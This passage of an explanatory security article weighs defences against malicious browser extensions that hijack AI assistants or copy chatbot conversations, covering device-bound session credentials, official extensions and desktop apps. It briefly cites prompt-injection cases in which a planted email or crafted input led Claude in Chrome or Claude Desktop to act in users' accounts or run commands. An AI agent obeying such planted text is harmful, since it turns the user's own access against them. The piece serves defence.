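Browser makers can keep extensions out of sensitive areas for all users, as employers do by policy for their staff. The built-in assistant is the easiest place to start, because few legitimate extensions need to alter it. Google and Microsoft had already fixed the BragJack flaws in Chrome and Edge when 窓の杜's *たった1つの拡張機能で5つのWebブラウザーのAIを乗っ取れちゃう!?* (2026) covered them, so users only had to install the update.

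Blocking extensions from chatbot websites by default would protect many more people but disrupt more legitimate uses. It would have stopped Urban VPN from copying conversations, but it would also disable legitimate extensions that export chats or sort them into folders. A browser could instead exclude chatbots from the "all websites" permission and ask users to approve access to them separately. Developers would then have to justify access to ChatGPT, which would be harder for a VPN or coupon finder than for a chat organiser. No major browser appears to have tried this.

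Protection for logins is further along. Google's Device Bound Session Credentials tie a login cookie to one computer. The browser creates a pair of cryptographic keys and, on Windows, protects them with a security chip, as Rubery explains in *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*. The website can then ask the browser to prove it still has the private key. Someone who copies the cookie to another computer can't provide that proof.

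Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, announced the public release of these credentials for Chrome on Windows in April, with macOS to follow. According to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials* (2026), the credentials became the default in May for users of Google Workspace, the company's email and office service for organisations.

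Hardware-bound session protection has the best evidence of these measures. CyberInsider's *Chrome rolls out hardware bound session protection to combat infostealer malware* reports that Google's data from early deployments showed a measurable drop in successful session hijackings on services that had adopted the system. Google was assessing its own product, but it compared results on live services.

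The protection works only on websites that adopt it, so a user can't turn it on for a chatbot whose maker hasn't. It protects cookies, but the 16 ChatGPT add-ons took a token from the page's requests to OpenAI, and that token might not have the same protection. It also doesn't stop a hostile extension that stays in the browser, which can read pages and act in the account on the user's own computer without taking the login elsewhere.

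### Is an official extension safer than a wrapper?

The security company Expel recommends steering people toward tools made by the AI companies, according to VPNCentral's *New "prompt poaching" attack steals AI chats through malicious browser extensions*. Pal (2026), in *ChatGPT is coming for one of Google's smartest Chrome features*, describes OpenAI's extension as offering page summaries, explanations and task automation. These features cover most of what people install third-party wrappers for, so Expel's advice has become easier to follow.

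An official extension removes a middleman, so the user no longer has to judge whether an unknown company is honest or might sell the product to someone who isn't. People who went directly to OpenAI's extension would have avoided the AITOPIA imitations and the AiFrame assistants.

This measure doesn't protect against other extensions, such as Urban VPN, that copy chats from a chatbot's website. Anthropic saves most subscribers' Claude in Chrome sessions to their accounts, so a hostile extension might be able to read a session later if the user reopened it on Claude's website.

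An official extension also puts more access behind one account, which may hold years of conversations, text and screenshots from the user's pages, and connections to email and files. If the extension can also act in signed-in accounts, one planted email can do far more damage than it could through a wrapper that only returns text, as Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome showed.

Whether an official extension is safer than an unfamiliar wrapper depends on what the user turns on. Someone who only wants summaries is probably better off with the official extension, provided they limit which sites it can read and don't let it act. Someone who lets it send messages and fill in forms exchanges the risk of a dishonest publisher for a greater risk from planted text. That risk may be worth taking on a shopping site, but it is harder to justify in an inbox that can be used to reset the user's other passwords.

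Claude in Chrome requires a paid subscription. An official extension also limits the user to one company's models, while many wrappers offer several.

VPNCentral recommends a chatbot's desktop app as another alternative. This avoids some of the exposure because browser extensions can't read a conversation in a separate program the way they read one on a web page. But the user has to go back to copying text across by hand, and the protection weakens if they also open the same account in the browser. Some desktop apps can also run commands on the computer, as the Dispatch attack on Claude Desktop showed, so those features are best left off unless the user needs them.
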